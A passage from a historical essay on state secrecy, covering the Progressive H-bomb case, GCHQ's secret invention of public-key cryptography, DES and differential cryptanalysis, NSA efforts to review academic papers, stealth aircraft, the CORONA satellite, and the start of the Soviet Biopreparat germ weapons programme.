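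On 25 April four Argonne scientists complained about these disclosures in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Department classified the letter. Seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found two detailed weapons reports from the 1950s on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and in June the judge ruled that such a mistake did not make their contents public.

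Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, ended the matter. He had been running a competition to see who could first get a hydrogen bomb design classified by the Department. On 27 August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing what he had worked out from public sources, and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order to stop a student paper in Berkeley from printing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September, and other papers were ready to follow.

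An injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret, and the government dropped both cases. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The court order had delayed it by about six months. It is unknown whether the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, but no sixth country has demonstrated one beyond dispute. India claimed to have tested one in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, but outside experts have questioned both claims.

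### What the courts never decided

The case ended before the appeal court could rule, so it is unclear how much weight the injunction has as a precedent. The judge held that "communicating" included publishing in a magazine, but he did not directly address whether the government may treat a private citizen's own ideas as born secret. It is also unsettled when a collection of public facts becomes a secret, and whether leaked information is still legally secret. The House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on these questions in 1980 but put off its conclusions because the Justice Department had not yet supplied the newly released court papers.

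At a hearing in March 1980, an official claimed that the Act had worked. Representative Paul McCloskey objected that it had not suppressed the information, and suggested that the threat of prosecution was more useful to the Department than the law itself. One of the Department's lawyers answered that this "may very well be true". The earlier record supports McCloskey's suggestion, because *Scientific American* and the uranium companies had all given way to a request. In June the Department told the committee that the Act had been an "effective legal mechanism", since the government had obtained court orders in both cases. In September the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, so no criminal trial would test the doctrine.

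The Department has since limited its own use of the power. Under a 1998 rule, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary may declare privately produced information to be Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. According to Quist, the first such decision came on 26 June 2001 and concerned a process for separating isotopes with lasers.

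## Public-key cryptography: invented in secret, reinvented in the open

When Martin Hellman worked on codes at Stanford University in the 1970s, many of his colleagues thought the subject was "born classified", like the secrets of the atomic bomb. He recalled this in a 1997 New York Times article, which UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000) reprints. No American law gave codes that status, but few people outside governments studied them. In 1976 Hellman and Whitfield Diffie published the idea of public-key cryptography, which British government cryptographers had kept secret for six years.

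### What the invention does

Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, a long number used to scramble and unscramble the text. Someone had to carry the key from one to the other. Public-key cryptography gives each person a pair of linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the public key to a padlock that Bob leaves at every post office, which anyone can snap shut on a box but only Bob can open.

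Public-key cryptography mattered to armies and spies because they spent heavily on delivering keys, and because cheap, strong encryption would make other people's messages harder to read. It mattered to commerce because it lets a shop and a customer who have never met exchange card details securely over the internet. The same mathematics also lets the holder of a private key sign a message with a digital signature that anyone can check but nobody else could have produced.

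### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces were using more and more coding devices, each with keys that had to be delivered, stored and destroyed. In G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), the mathematician Clifford Cocks says the rising cost of managing these keys led his colleague James Ellis to look for a better method. Both worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in the branch that supplied the government with codes.

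Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that a sender and recipient had to share a secret. Then he found a 1944 Bell Telephone report that described a way to protect a telephone call. The recipient would add noise to the line while the other person spoke, then subtract it, which only the recipient could do. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he asked himself in bed one night whether written messages could be protected the same way, and proved within minutes that they could.

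His proof used three enormous look-up tables that anyone could see, including an eavesdropper. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result and the message in the second table and sends back the entry found there. The recipient then looks up this entry and the secret number in the third table to recover the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work back to the message without the secret number. Such tables would be impossible to build, though, since the first alone would have 2<sup>100</sup> entries.

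Ellis wrote this up in January 1970. Cocks writes in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008) that GCHQ's chief mathematician was impressed but could not think how to implement it. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem until 1973 without success.

Cocks heard about the problem of non-secret encryption some six weeks after joining GCHQ and had the basis of a solution overnight. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes the method. The recipient chooses two large primes, P and Q, and sends only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N and sends the remainder after dividing by N. The recipient can easily reverse this because they know P and Q. An eavesdropper would have to find the two primes from N, which takes far too long if they are large enough.

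Cocks's childhood friend Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon found another method, which he described in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). It was like sending a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. The method worked in principle but needed three transmissions.

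That autumn Williamson thought of a simpler scheme, in which two people create a shared key in public. Suppose both know the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the sixth power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The other secretly picks 7, does the same and sends 11. The first then raises 11 to the sixth power, and the second raises 15 to the seventh. After dividing by 17, both have a remainder of 8, which they can use as a key. With very large numbers, an eavesdropper has no known efficient way to find the key from the numbers they sent. He did not write the scheme up until August 1976.

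### The same results in public

Diffie took up the problem because of distrust rather than cost. In the systems he knew of, users had to trust a central office that gave out the keys. He wanted a system in which people had to trust only those they were talking to. He met Hellman in September 1974, and they began holding weekly seminars. Another student, Ralph Merkle, was independently working on a way for strangers to communicate securely. Diffie persuaded a friend of Merkle's that this was impossible, then went back to thinking about the problem.

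Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976. In November they published the simpler scheme that Williamson had already invented in secret, now called Diffie–Hellman. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in April 1977 with a method now called RSA, after their initials. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA.

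| Step | Secret work | Open publication | GCHQ's lead | From secret work to December 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 27 years 11 months |
| RSA | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years 1 month |
| Diffie–Hellman, from conception | Williamson, autumn 1974 | November 1976 | about 2 years | about 23 years |
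| Diffie–Hellman, from the written note | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | about 3 months | 21 years 4 months |

Cocks dates Diffie and Hellman's first paper to January 1976, which would cut Ellis's lead to six years. Williamson's lead is the least certain. *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997), which passed on the news to a mailing list, dated the British discovery of Diffie–Hellman to 1974. However, the January 1974 paper describes the two-padlock method, and the autumn date comes from Cocks's later account.

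The lead in each row is the technical lag, and the rival lag for the content was at most as long. The public lag is far longer, because outsiders couldn't be sure until December 1997 that GCHQ had been first.

### How the secret lasted until 1997

Only a few mathematicians and engineers knew about the work, and all had accepted secrecy as part of the job. Williamson said he felt bad when others published the solution, but that this was "just one of the restrictions you work under". Their results filled a few short papers. There was no factory for local people to talk about, and because GCHQ never used the methods, there was no machine for an enemy to capture or a soldier to describe. After Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group published, the main secret left was who had been first, which spies had little reason to steal.

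Some of the secret leaked. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* says that GCHQ had told its intelligence allies, and that academics often asked Cocks awkward questions about rumours. In the early 1980s Diffie learned that Admiral Bobby Inman, director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had claimed that the NSA discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has substantiated this. An acquaintance at the NSA also gave Diffie hints about Ellis, according to the blog Leancrew (2013), which cites Steven Levy's book *Crypto*. Diffie met Ellis in 1982, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. Ellis told him, "You did much more with this than we did", but would not explain. Diffie therefore knew something of the secret about 15 years before the public did.

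Ellis wrote his history in 1987, after he retired. He believed that cryptographers should reveal their secrets only once it was clear that nobody could benefit from keeping them. The methods had been public for a decade when he wrote it, but GCHQ still classified his paper, though at a low level, and withheld it. The agency published the paper in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. At the time, Cocks was due to speak at a conference and expected questions about his early work. GCHQ had also started advising the whole British government on secure communications, and wanted to appear more open.

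Almost all the evidence that GCHQ invented public-key cryptography first comes from GCHQ itself. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, reported that the agency had put versions of the papers on its website but refused to provide the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because historians could not check whether anyone had altered the text or the dates. Diffie nevertheless accepted the substance of the claim. According to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*, GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 reports in March 2016 to accompany a speech by its director at MIT.

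### Why GCHQ gained little from its lead

GCHQ had wanted to save money, but its engineers concluded that the new methods would cost too much. The methods needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Cocks still thinks the decision was right at the time. Researchers working in the open also had to wait for better computers, and commercial products appeared only from about 1985.

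Besides cost, GCHQ worried about authentication, or proving who sent a message. Digital signatures solve this problem, but the British did not think of them, as Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. Diffie and Hellman did, and weapons designers soon saw a use for them in arms control. Campbell reports that one leading American designer first read about the idea in *Scientific American*, and that by 1986 monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan used RSA.

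Secrecy also made it harder to judge whether a method was secure. In a 1976 note, Williamson wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove the method secure. He also hoped that someone who knew more number theory would find suitable values for one part of it. Campbell points out that Williamson could ask only people with clearance, whereas an academic could have asked experts anywhere in the world. Researchers working in the open could not prove their methods secure either, but many people tried to break them. Shamir broke a rival scheme by Merkle and Hellman in 1982, while RSA and Diffie–Hellman survived and became standard. Years of failed attacks on these two gave users a reason for confidence that Williamson did not have.

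Campbell concludes that GCHQ never understood the significance of its discovery. That seems fair for digital signatures and for commerce, which Cocks admits he did not foresee. But GCHQ's customers were soldiers and officials who already had couriers, so an expensive, unproven system offered them little in 1976.

### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974–1994

American cryptographers kept a more immediately useful secret over roughly the same years. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit secret key. In each round, eight small tables called S-boxes each replace a group of six bits with a group of four.

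By 1974, IBM's designers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers like DES, later called differential cryptanalysis. Every round of DES mixes in bits of the unknown key, so an attacker can't trace a single message far. But if the attacker compares the encryption of two messages that differ in a known way, the key affects both equally and cancels out of the difference entering the S-boxes. Some input differences then produce particular output differences more often than chance would. With enough pairs, the attacker can follow a likely pattern of differences through the rounds and work out parts of the key.

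The designers chose S-boxes that would weaken these patterns. For any given difference between two inputs, an S-box has 32 possible input pairs, and the designers allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that after talks with the NSA, the IBM team kept quiet because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced America's advantage over other countries.

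The NSA had advised IBM, and the silence led many to suspect that the agency had hidden a weakness in DES that only it could exploit. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* reports on an inquiry into whether the agency had acted improperly. The suspicion had some basis. According to an encyclopedia article copied by SolarSPELL, the NSA helped strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, which would have made it much easier to try every key. The two sides settled on 56 bits.

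Outsiders began to find the technique in the late 1980s. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break an early version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir described the general method in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). They could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. They later estimated that to break the full 16 rounds, an attacker would need the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages the attacker had chosen, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

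DES had just enough rounds to withstand differential cryptanalysis, and its S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random tables would have. This was very unlikely to be a coincidence, so anyone who knew the technique could suspect from the published standard that the designers had known it too. Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this in 1994. He had an interest in defending DES, but readers could check the design criteria he gave against tables that had been public since the 1970s. Historians had no comparable way to check GCHQ's papers independently.

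The technical lag was about 16 years and the public lag about 20. The secret was valuable for most of that time because others, such as NTT, kept designing ciphers without knowing about the attack. It is not publicly known whether the NSA used the attack to read anyone's messages.

### The NSA against the academics

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* quotes his complaint that the IEEE was "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption". American export rules treated such articles as weapons, and Meyer warned that authors might face prosecution. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes his warning as unofficial. The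 NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but, according to an internal history, regarded their method as classified anyway.

Stanford's lawyer believed that applying the rules to Hellman's papers would be unconstitutional. But Hellman later explained that a court case could have lasted years and ruined a young researcher's career. He already had a permanent post, so on the lawyer's advice he presented the papers himself that October instead of letting his students Merkle and Steve Pohlig do it.

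Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977 to 1981, wanted researchers to show the agency their papers before publishing them. The main reason, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*, was that foreign governments could use the research to build codes that the NSA would find harder to break. Diffie and Landau (2002) write that the government sought the same "born classified" control over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy. In 1980 the NSA also tried to take over funding for some mathematics proposals submitted to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau warned that mathematicians were losing their freedom from government control, as physicists had at Los Alamos.

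In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education proposed a compromise in which authors and journals would voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review. The National Science Foundation's advisers on mathematics and computing called this a "direct and serious threat" to its task of supporting basic research. Researchers also argued that businesses and private citizens needed good encryption. A National Academy of Sciences review in 1982 concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology.

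Gregory Breit's voluntary system had worked in 1940 because physicists ran it themselves and feared a German bomb. The NSA was asking academics to accept its review even though it wanted other people's codes to stay weak. A voluntary American system also had no influence over researchers abroad, such as Biham and Shamir, who wrote their paper on differential cryptanalysis at the Weizmann Institute in Israel.

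Even within the United States, the NSA could not rely on cooperation. In 1989 it asked Xerox to restrict a paper by a Xerox scientist on fast, inexpensive encryption. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the request, obtained a copy and sent it over a computer network to more than 8,000 sites. According to Sean (2015), in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*, Inman later thought he had worried too much about academic research, and said he should have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

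## Stealth aircraft and the CORONA satellite

GCHQ's cryptographers had only a few short papers to hide. The American military's stealth aircraft, which radar could barely detect, and its CORONA satellite, which photographed the Soviet Union, were harder to keep secret because both needed large budgets, many contractors and repeated flights. The Soviets knew of the stealth research within about a year, but the Pentagon released no photograph of a stealth aircraft until 1988, 14 years after the work began. CORONA's photographs stayed secret for more than 34 years.

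### A secret aircraft built on a published theory

Radar detects an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo. Engineers express the strength of the echo as the aircraft's radar cross-section, σ. A radar's maximum detection range is proportional to σ<sup>1/4</sup>, so even a large cut in the echo shortens the range only modestly. The US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, began the stealth programme in 1974. They wanted Soviet radars to detect American aircraft at only a tenth of the usual range, which meant cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, compares this to shrinking an aircraft to the size of a gnat.

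Designers made full-sized aircraft harder to detect by using materials that absorb radar waves and, more importantly, shapes that reflect the waves away from the radar. To choose a shape, they had to predict its echo, and the existing theory had gaps. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, filled some of these gaps with a theory of diffraction that covered how edges scatter radar waves. He published it openly in Russian. A US Air Force programme translated it, and engineers at the aircraft maker Northrop recognised it as a breakthrough.

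Collier (2026) reports in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* that Ufimtsev's institute also tried applying the theory to aircraft, but that the Soviet military showed no interest. Northrop's early work on the theory was unclassified, and the Air Force made it available to Northrop's competitor Lockheed. Part of the programme's content was therefore in print before the programme existed.

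Building the aircraft was the hard part. The panels needed unprecedented precision, and many of the radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Much of the necessary skill was tacit knowledge, which workers gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Kelly Johnson, the founder of Lockheed's "Skunk Works" design office, said the Soviets could not have copied an earlier aircraft, the SR-71, even from the blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough.

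### What became known, and when

The stealth programme began at Confidential, the lowest grade of secrecy. Westwick says it became a special access programme, the strictest category, in 1976, while the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981) gives 1977. Either date was too late to hide the programme's existence from the Soviets, who had learned of it from American trade magazines by 1975.

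On 23 July 1976 *Aerospace Daily* reported that Lockheed was building a one-man stealth aircraft for DARPA in Burbank, California, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane* pointed out four years later. *Aerospace Daily* had the right company, sponsor and purpose, but was probably wrong to name Johnson as the builder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Johnson had told his successor, Ben Rich, that the prototype would never fly.

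| Date | Event | What outsiders could learn | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | Trade magazines report the research | A stealth project existed | Whether it would work |
| 1977 | Have Blue, Lockheed's prototype, first flies | Nothing new | The successful flights |
| August 1980 | The Pentagon announces stealth | The technology worked and several test vehicles had flown | Methods, individual aircraft, budgets and dates |
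| 1981 | The F-117, Lockheed's attack aircraft, first flies | Nothing new | The existence of a production aircraft |
| 1983 | The F-117 enters service | Nothing new | Its readiness for war |
| July 1986 | An F-117 crashes; a model kit causes alarm in Congress | A secret fighter probably existed | Its real name and shape |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon acknowledges the F-117 | Its existence and general appearance | Its detailed performance and methods |

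The Air Force based the F-117 at a remote airfield in Nevada and flew it only at night until the Pentagon acknowledged it, so few people could see the aircraft or photograph it clearly. These precautions kept its shape secret, but they could not hide the programme's growing budget. In 1980 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said annual funding was perhaps a hundred times what it had been at the start. As the programme grew, more contractors, officials and legislators had to know about it, which made leaks more likely, as one would expect from Pozen's account of secrecy.

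### The announcement of August 1980

The press had published little about stealth since 1977, partly because Benjamin Schemmer, editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, withheld an article at the Pentagon's request. He had written the fairly detailed piece in June 1978 from unclassified sources. On 28 June 1980, *The Washington Post* mentioned a secret bomber "invisible to enemy radar", and longer reports followed in August.

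On 20 August Perry briefed the House Armed Services Committee and stressed the need for absolute secrecy. That evening ABC News broadcast a report with charts and drawings, and one committee member complained that television viewers had received clearer information than Congress. Two days later Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not intercept.

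Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), a transcript of the announcement, shows that Brown and Perry still meant to protect the techniques and how well each worked, as well as the characteristics, funding and schedules of individual aircraft. Brown also refused to name the contractors. Like Groves with the Smyth Report, he was giving up the secret of the programme's existence to protect technical details. When a reporter objected that stories about an invisible bomber had already appeared in March 1979, Brown asked why, in that case, the reporters had all come.

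Republicans suspected a political motive. President Carter was running for re-election against Ronald Reagan, who attacked him for cancelling the B-1 bomber in 1977, and a new bomber that radar could barely detect gave Carter a useful answer to that criticism. Brown denied any political purpose and said the leaks had left him no credible alternative.

A Democrat-led House subcommittee concluded that the announcement was meant to make the administration look good. It had some evidence, since Perry had offered Schemmer new information on 18 August and urged him to publish it by the 21st, and the Pentagon did not request an investigation of the leaks until the 26th. Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, testified that Carter had ordered the original leaks to create an excuse for the announcement, but Carter denied it and the subcommittee could not establish the truth. Perry's explanation also fits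 the evidence, because he had already warned Brown that the programme's existence could not stay secret much longer. The Pentagon probably gave up the secret because of the leaks, though the election may explain why it publicised the achievement so eagerly.

General Richard Ellis, who commanded the American bomber force, feared that years of warning would let the Soviets defeat the new aircraft. The announcement confirmed that the technology worked, which rumours could not. But in the 1991 Gulf War, more than a decade later, Iraq's strong radar defences failed to detect the F-117, and Iraq shot none down.

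Westwick adds that the leaks had some benefits. Published estimates of the radar cross-section of the B-2, Northrop's stealth bomber, ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre, which made it harder for Soviet analysts to judge the real figure. Leaks could also help deterrence, because an enemy has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it.

### The model kit and the second election

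By the mid-1980s the press was calling the unacknowledged fighter the "F-19". In July 1986 one of the aircraft crashed in California, though the Los Angeles Times' *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing* places the crash in Nevada, where the aircraft were based. Mental Floss' *The ’80s Toy That Was Considered a Threat to National Security* recounts that Representative Ron Wyden held up a plastic kit of the "F-19" at a congressional hearing that month and complained that model makers were selling what he, "as a member of Congress", was "not even allowed to see".

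The kit's makers guessed wrongly that the aircraft had smooth curves. The F-117 had flat panels, so the kit showed how well the Air Force had kept its shape secret. Congress had more reason to worry about the documents missing from Lockheed. These reportedly included blueprints, photographs and films of the fighter, and some had been unaccounted for since 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*. The Pentagon withheld some of its payments to Lockheed.

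In October 1988, shortly before another presidential election, the Pentagon planned to show the F-117 stealth fighter to the press. Congressional sources said Vice-President George Bush's campaign had pressed for the briefing. This time Democrats objected and threatened to quote Reagan's 1980 accusation that Carter's officials had revealed a military secret for political gain. The Pentagon cancelled the briefing and acknowledged the aircraft in November, after the vote.

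The United States acknowledged the F-117 seven years after its first flight and five years after it entered service. Britain, America's closest ally, had learned of the aircraft only in late 1985. When the acknowledgement came, the Soviets had known of the stealth programme for 13 years, though this does not show when they identified the F-117 itself. Counting from 1974, they took about a year to learn of the programme, and readers of the trade press could learn of it at about the same time.

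### How Congress found out, and what it changed

At first, few if any members of Congress knew of the stealth programme. By Collier's count, eight members of the armed services and defence spending committees later knew. They had to persuade colleagues to approve money without explaining what it would buy.

Budget documents could still reveal that a secret programme existed. Maroni (1989) notes in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* that some entries had odd names, such as an Air Force research programme called BERNIE. The House Armed Services Committee calculated that the "black" budget rose eightfold between 1981 and 1986. Much of the increase went to the stealth bomber and a new cruise missile.

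In 1986 the committee's leaders, the Democrat Les Aspin and the Republican Bill Dickinson, asked Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, to release basic figures for both weapons. He released some, including an estimate of $36.6 billion for the bomber programme, or $277 million per aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Bomber Costs Revealed*. Senior members had received the information earlier that year but could not use it in public debate because it was classified. The Air Force eventually bought only about 20 of the bombers, at more than $2 billion each.

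A law of December 1987 required the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress on all existing special access programmes, justify new ones and explain the criteria for creating them. Congress also required cost and progress reports on the B-2, the cruise missile and a planned naval attack aircraft. It stated that releasing unclassified information about these three weapons would not harm national security. The public first saw the B-2 in November 1988, when Northrop rolled it out of its hangar.

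Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must also notify the defence committees and wait 30 days before starting a special access programme. Collier writes that the reporting requirements are still in law, but a note in the Code gives 31 December 2021 as the end date for the annual reports. The note does not mention the 30-day rule.

### CORONA: a satellite that the Soviets could track

The first American plan for a reconnaissance satellite, the Air Force's WS-117L of the mid-1950s, was less secret than the programme that grew out of it. WS-117L was classified, but officials reported its details to Congress. A group within the programme then proposed a deception in which the Air Force would announce that it had cancelled WS-117L in favour of a scientific satellite, while the CIA secretly restarted the work. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) describe this plan, known as Second Story, in *Secret Innovation*.

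The CIA and the Air Force began the CORONA satellite programme in 1958 under the cover name Discoverer. Officials could not hide the rocket launches, which took place on the California coast, so they presented them as scientific and engineering flights. After a long run of failures, an Air Force plane caught a film capsule in mid-air over the Pacific on 19 August 1960. CORONA satellites photographed the Soviet Union and other countries until 1972.

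The Soviet Union understood the general purpose of American reconnaissance satellites long before the American government admitted it. In 1962 it asked the United Nations to condemn gathering intelligence by satellite, but it dropped the demand the following year, by which time it was flying photographic satellites of its own. The rival lag for the existence of the American satellites was therefore at most about two years from the first film. President Carter publicly confirmed in 1978 that the United States used reconnaissance satellites, and President Clinton ordered the CORONA photographs declassified in February 1995. From the same starting point, the public lag was about 18 years for the general fact and 34½ years for official disclosure of CORONA.

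Soviet radar could track a satellite, and Soviet engineers knew from their own work what a camera in orbit could do. Ordinary citizens had no such evidence, and Moscow had little reason to tell them because it wanted to keep using its own satellites. Washington probably feared that openly admitting to the flights would provoke protests from the countries it photographed and make it harder for Moscow to tolerate the flights. Soviet officials learned about stealth from magazines that anyone could buy, so their lead over American readers was much shorter than it had been with satellites.

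Keeping the photographs secret also prevented the Soviets from learning how much detail the cameras captured, and therefore what was worth hiding. The Soviets could track the satellites, so this was a better reason for keeping the images secret than for denying the programme's existence.

### Do secret organisations pursue riskier ideas?

Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy helps governments innovate because it lets researchers test ideas their managers would reject. Their model has one researcher and one manager. A small pilot study carries a political cost, *k*, and putting the finished invention into use carries another, *c*. Whoever makes a decision bears its full cost, while the other bears only a fraction, *x*.

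Suppose a pilot costs *k* = 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of showing that an idea is worth 10 units. The later cost is *c* = 6, of which a researcher working in secret bears a share *x* = 0.25. A manager can expect 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 from openly approving the pilot, which is less than the pilot's cost, and so refuses. The researcher can expect 0.2 × (10 − 1.5) = 1.7, so she runs the pilot, even though she and the manager value the idea and fear its costs equally.

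The manager also gains from not asking questions, because he still expects 0.8 from a possible success but bears only 0.25 of the pilot's cost. If he investigates, he has to stop the work or take responsibility for it. A manager may therefore choose not to monitor researchers even when monitoring is free. He still has to trust their reports, so in the model he does better with researchers who care little about the controversy but greatly about whether the final product will help the country.

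CORONA provides some evidence for the first part of the argument. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, would not let the WS-117L team build even mock-ups without his specific approval. Nobody had yet put a satellite in orbit, the administration was cutting military spending, and President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space. The team proposed moving the work to the CIA only after Quarles had refused to fund serious development. The CIA's director could spend money without giving Congress receipts.

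But the plan to restart the work in secret does not show that secret pilot research changed a manager's mind. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, openly showing that the basic technology worked. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case, so their main test does not cover the approval of CORONA in 1958. Few official records survive from the months when the project took shape, partly because officials preferred to discuss it in person.

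The other main case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the agency's director, authorised the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to run it, with $300,000 exempt from normal financial controls. Gottlieb's team secretly gave people LSD without their consent. After Frank Olson, an Army employee whom they had drugged, fell to his death from a hotel window, Dulles criticised Gottlieb in a letter but did not order an audit of the whole programme. After almost a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the methods were too unpredictable to be useful.

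Dulles's failure to investigate fits the prediction that managers prefer not to know. The evidence about motives is weaker, because Gottlieb never explained why he hid the details, and he later destroyed the files on the CIA director's instructions. The model counts harm to the victims only as political damage to officials, so an experiment can seem worthwhile to everyone in the model while seriously injuring people outside it.

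Two cases also cannot establish the wider prediction that secret research produces both more failures and more radical successes than open research. Testing that would require a fair sample of secret projects, including failures that governments have never disclosed. Stealth also fits the theory poorly. Its managers approved the first studies, which used published physics, at the lowest level of secrecy and imposed the strictest controls only once the idea looked promising. The original idea did not need secrecy, although secrecy later helped Lockheed work quickly, with fewer auditors and no questions from most of Congress.

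## Covert weapons programmes under arms treaties: Soviet germ weapons, Iraq, Iran and Syria

Stealth aircraft and the CORONA satellite broke no treaty, so the United States could announce them once secrecy stopped being useful. A government that builds a weapon it has promised not to has more to lose from disclosure, because its rivals can use the evidence to justify sanctions, inspections or war. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its germ weapons programme for about 16 years, and Iraq hid its main nuclear effort for about nine. Foreign intelligence found secret plants in Iran within two or three years.

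### Biopreparat

The Soviet germ weapons programme was already decades old by the 1970s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces it to a secret decree of 1928. Ten years later Marshal Kliment Voroshilov revealed it in a speech, saying the country was "fully prepared" to answer a gas or germ attack in kind. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers questioned captured Soviet soldiers about the laboratories, and in 1945 two of these officers told the Americans what they had learned.

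In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research aimed at producing them and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, so the treaty had no inspectors.

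By then Soviet leaders had already decided, between 1969 and 1971, to build a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw that the leadership would pay to catch up only if he offered it a weapon. He reportedly modelled his proposal on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to pursue nuclear weapons. That date is probably wrong, since fission was not discovered until that December, and Flerov's 1942 letter fits the description better.

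The Soviet side may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Reporters watched the Americans destroy their stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the Soviet programme later said that KGB officers had told them the Americans were still making germ weapons. Until mid-1971 the FBI had fed Soviet intelligence false reports that the American programme was continuing, although these reports do not appear in the Politburo papers that historians have seen.

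The Soviet government created Biopreparat in 1973 as a cover for the new programme, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001) of Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes. Biopreparat looked like a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. In 1974 the defence ministry offered Pasechnik his own biotechnology laboratory, an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly to help Soviet basic research compete with the West. He realised what the laboratory was for only once it was running.

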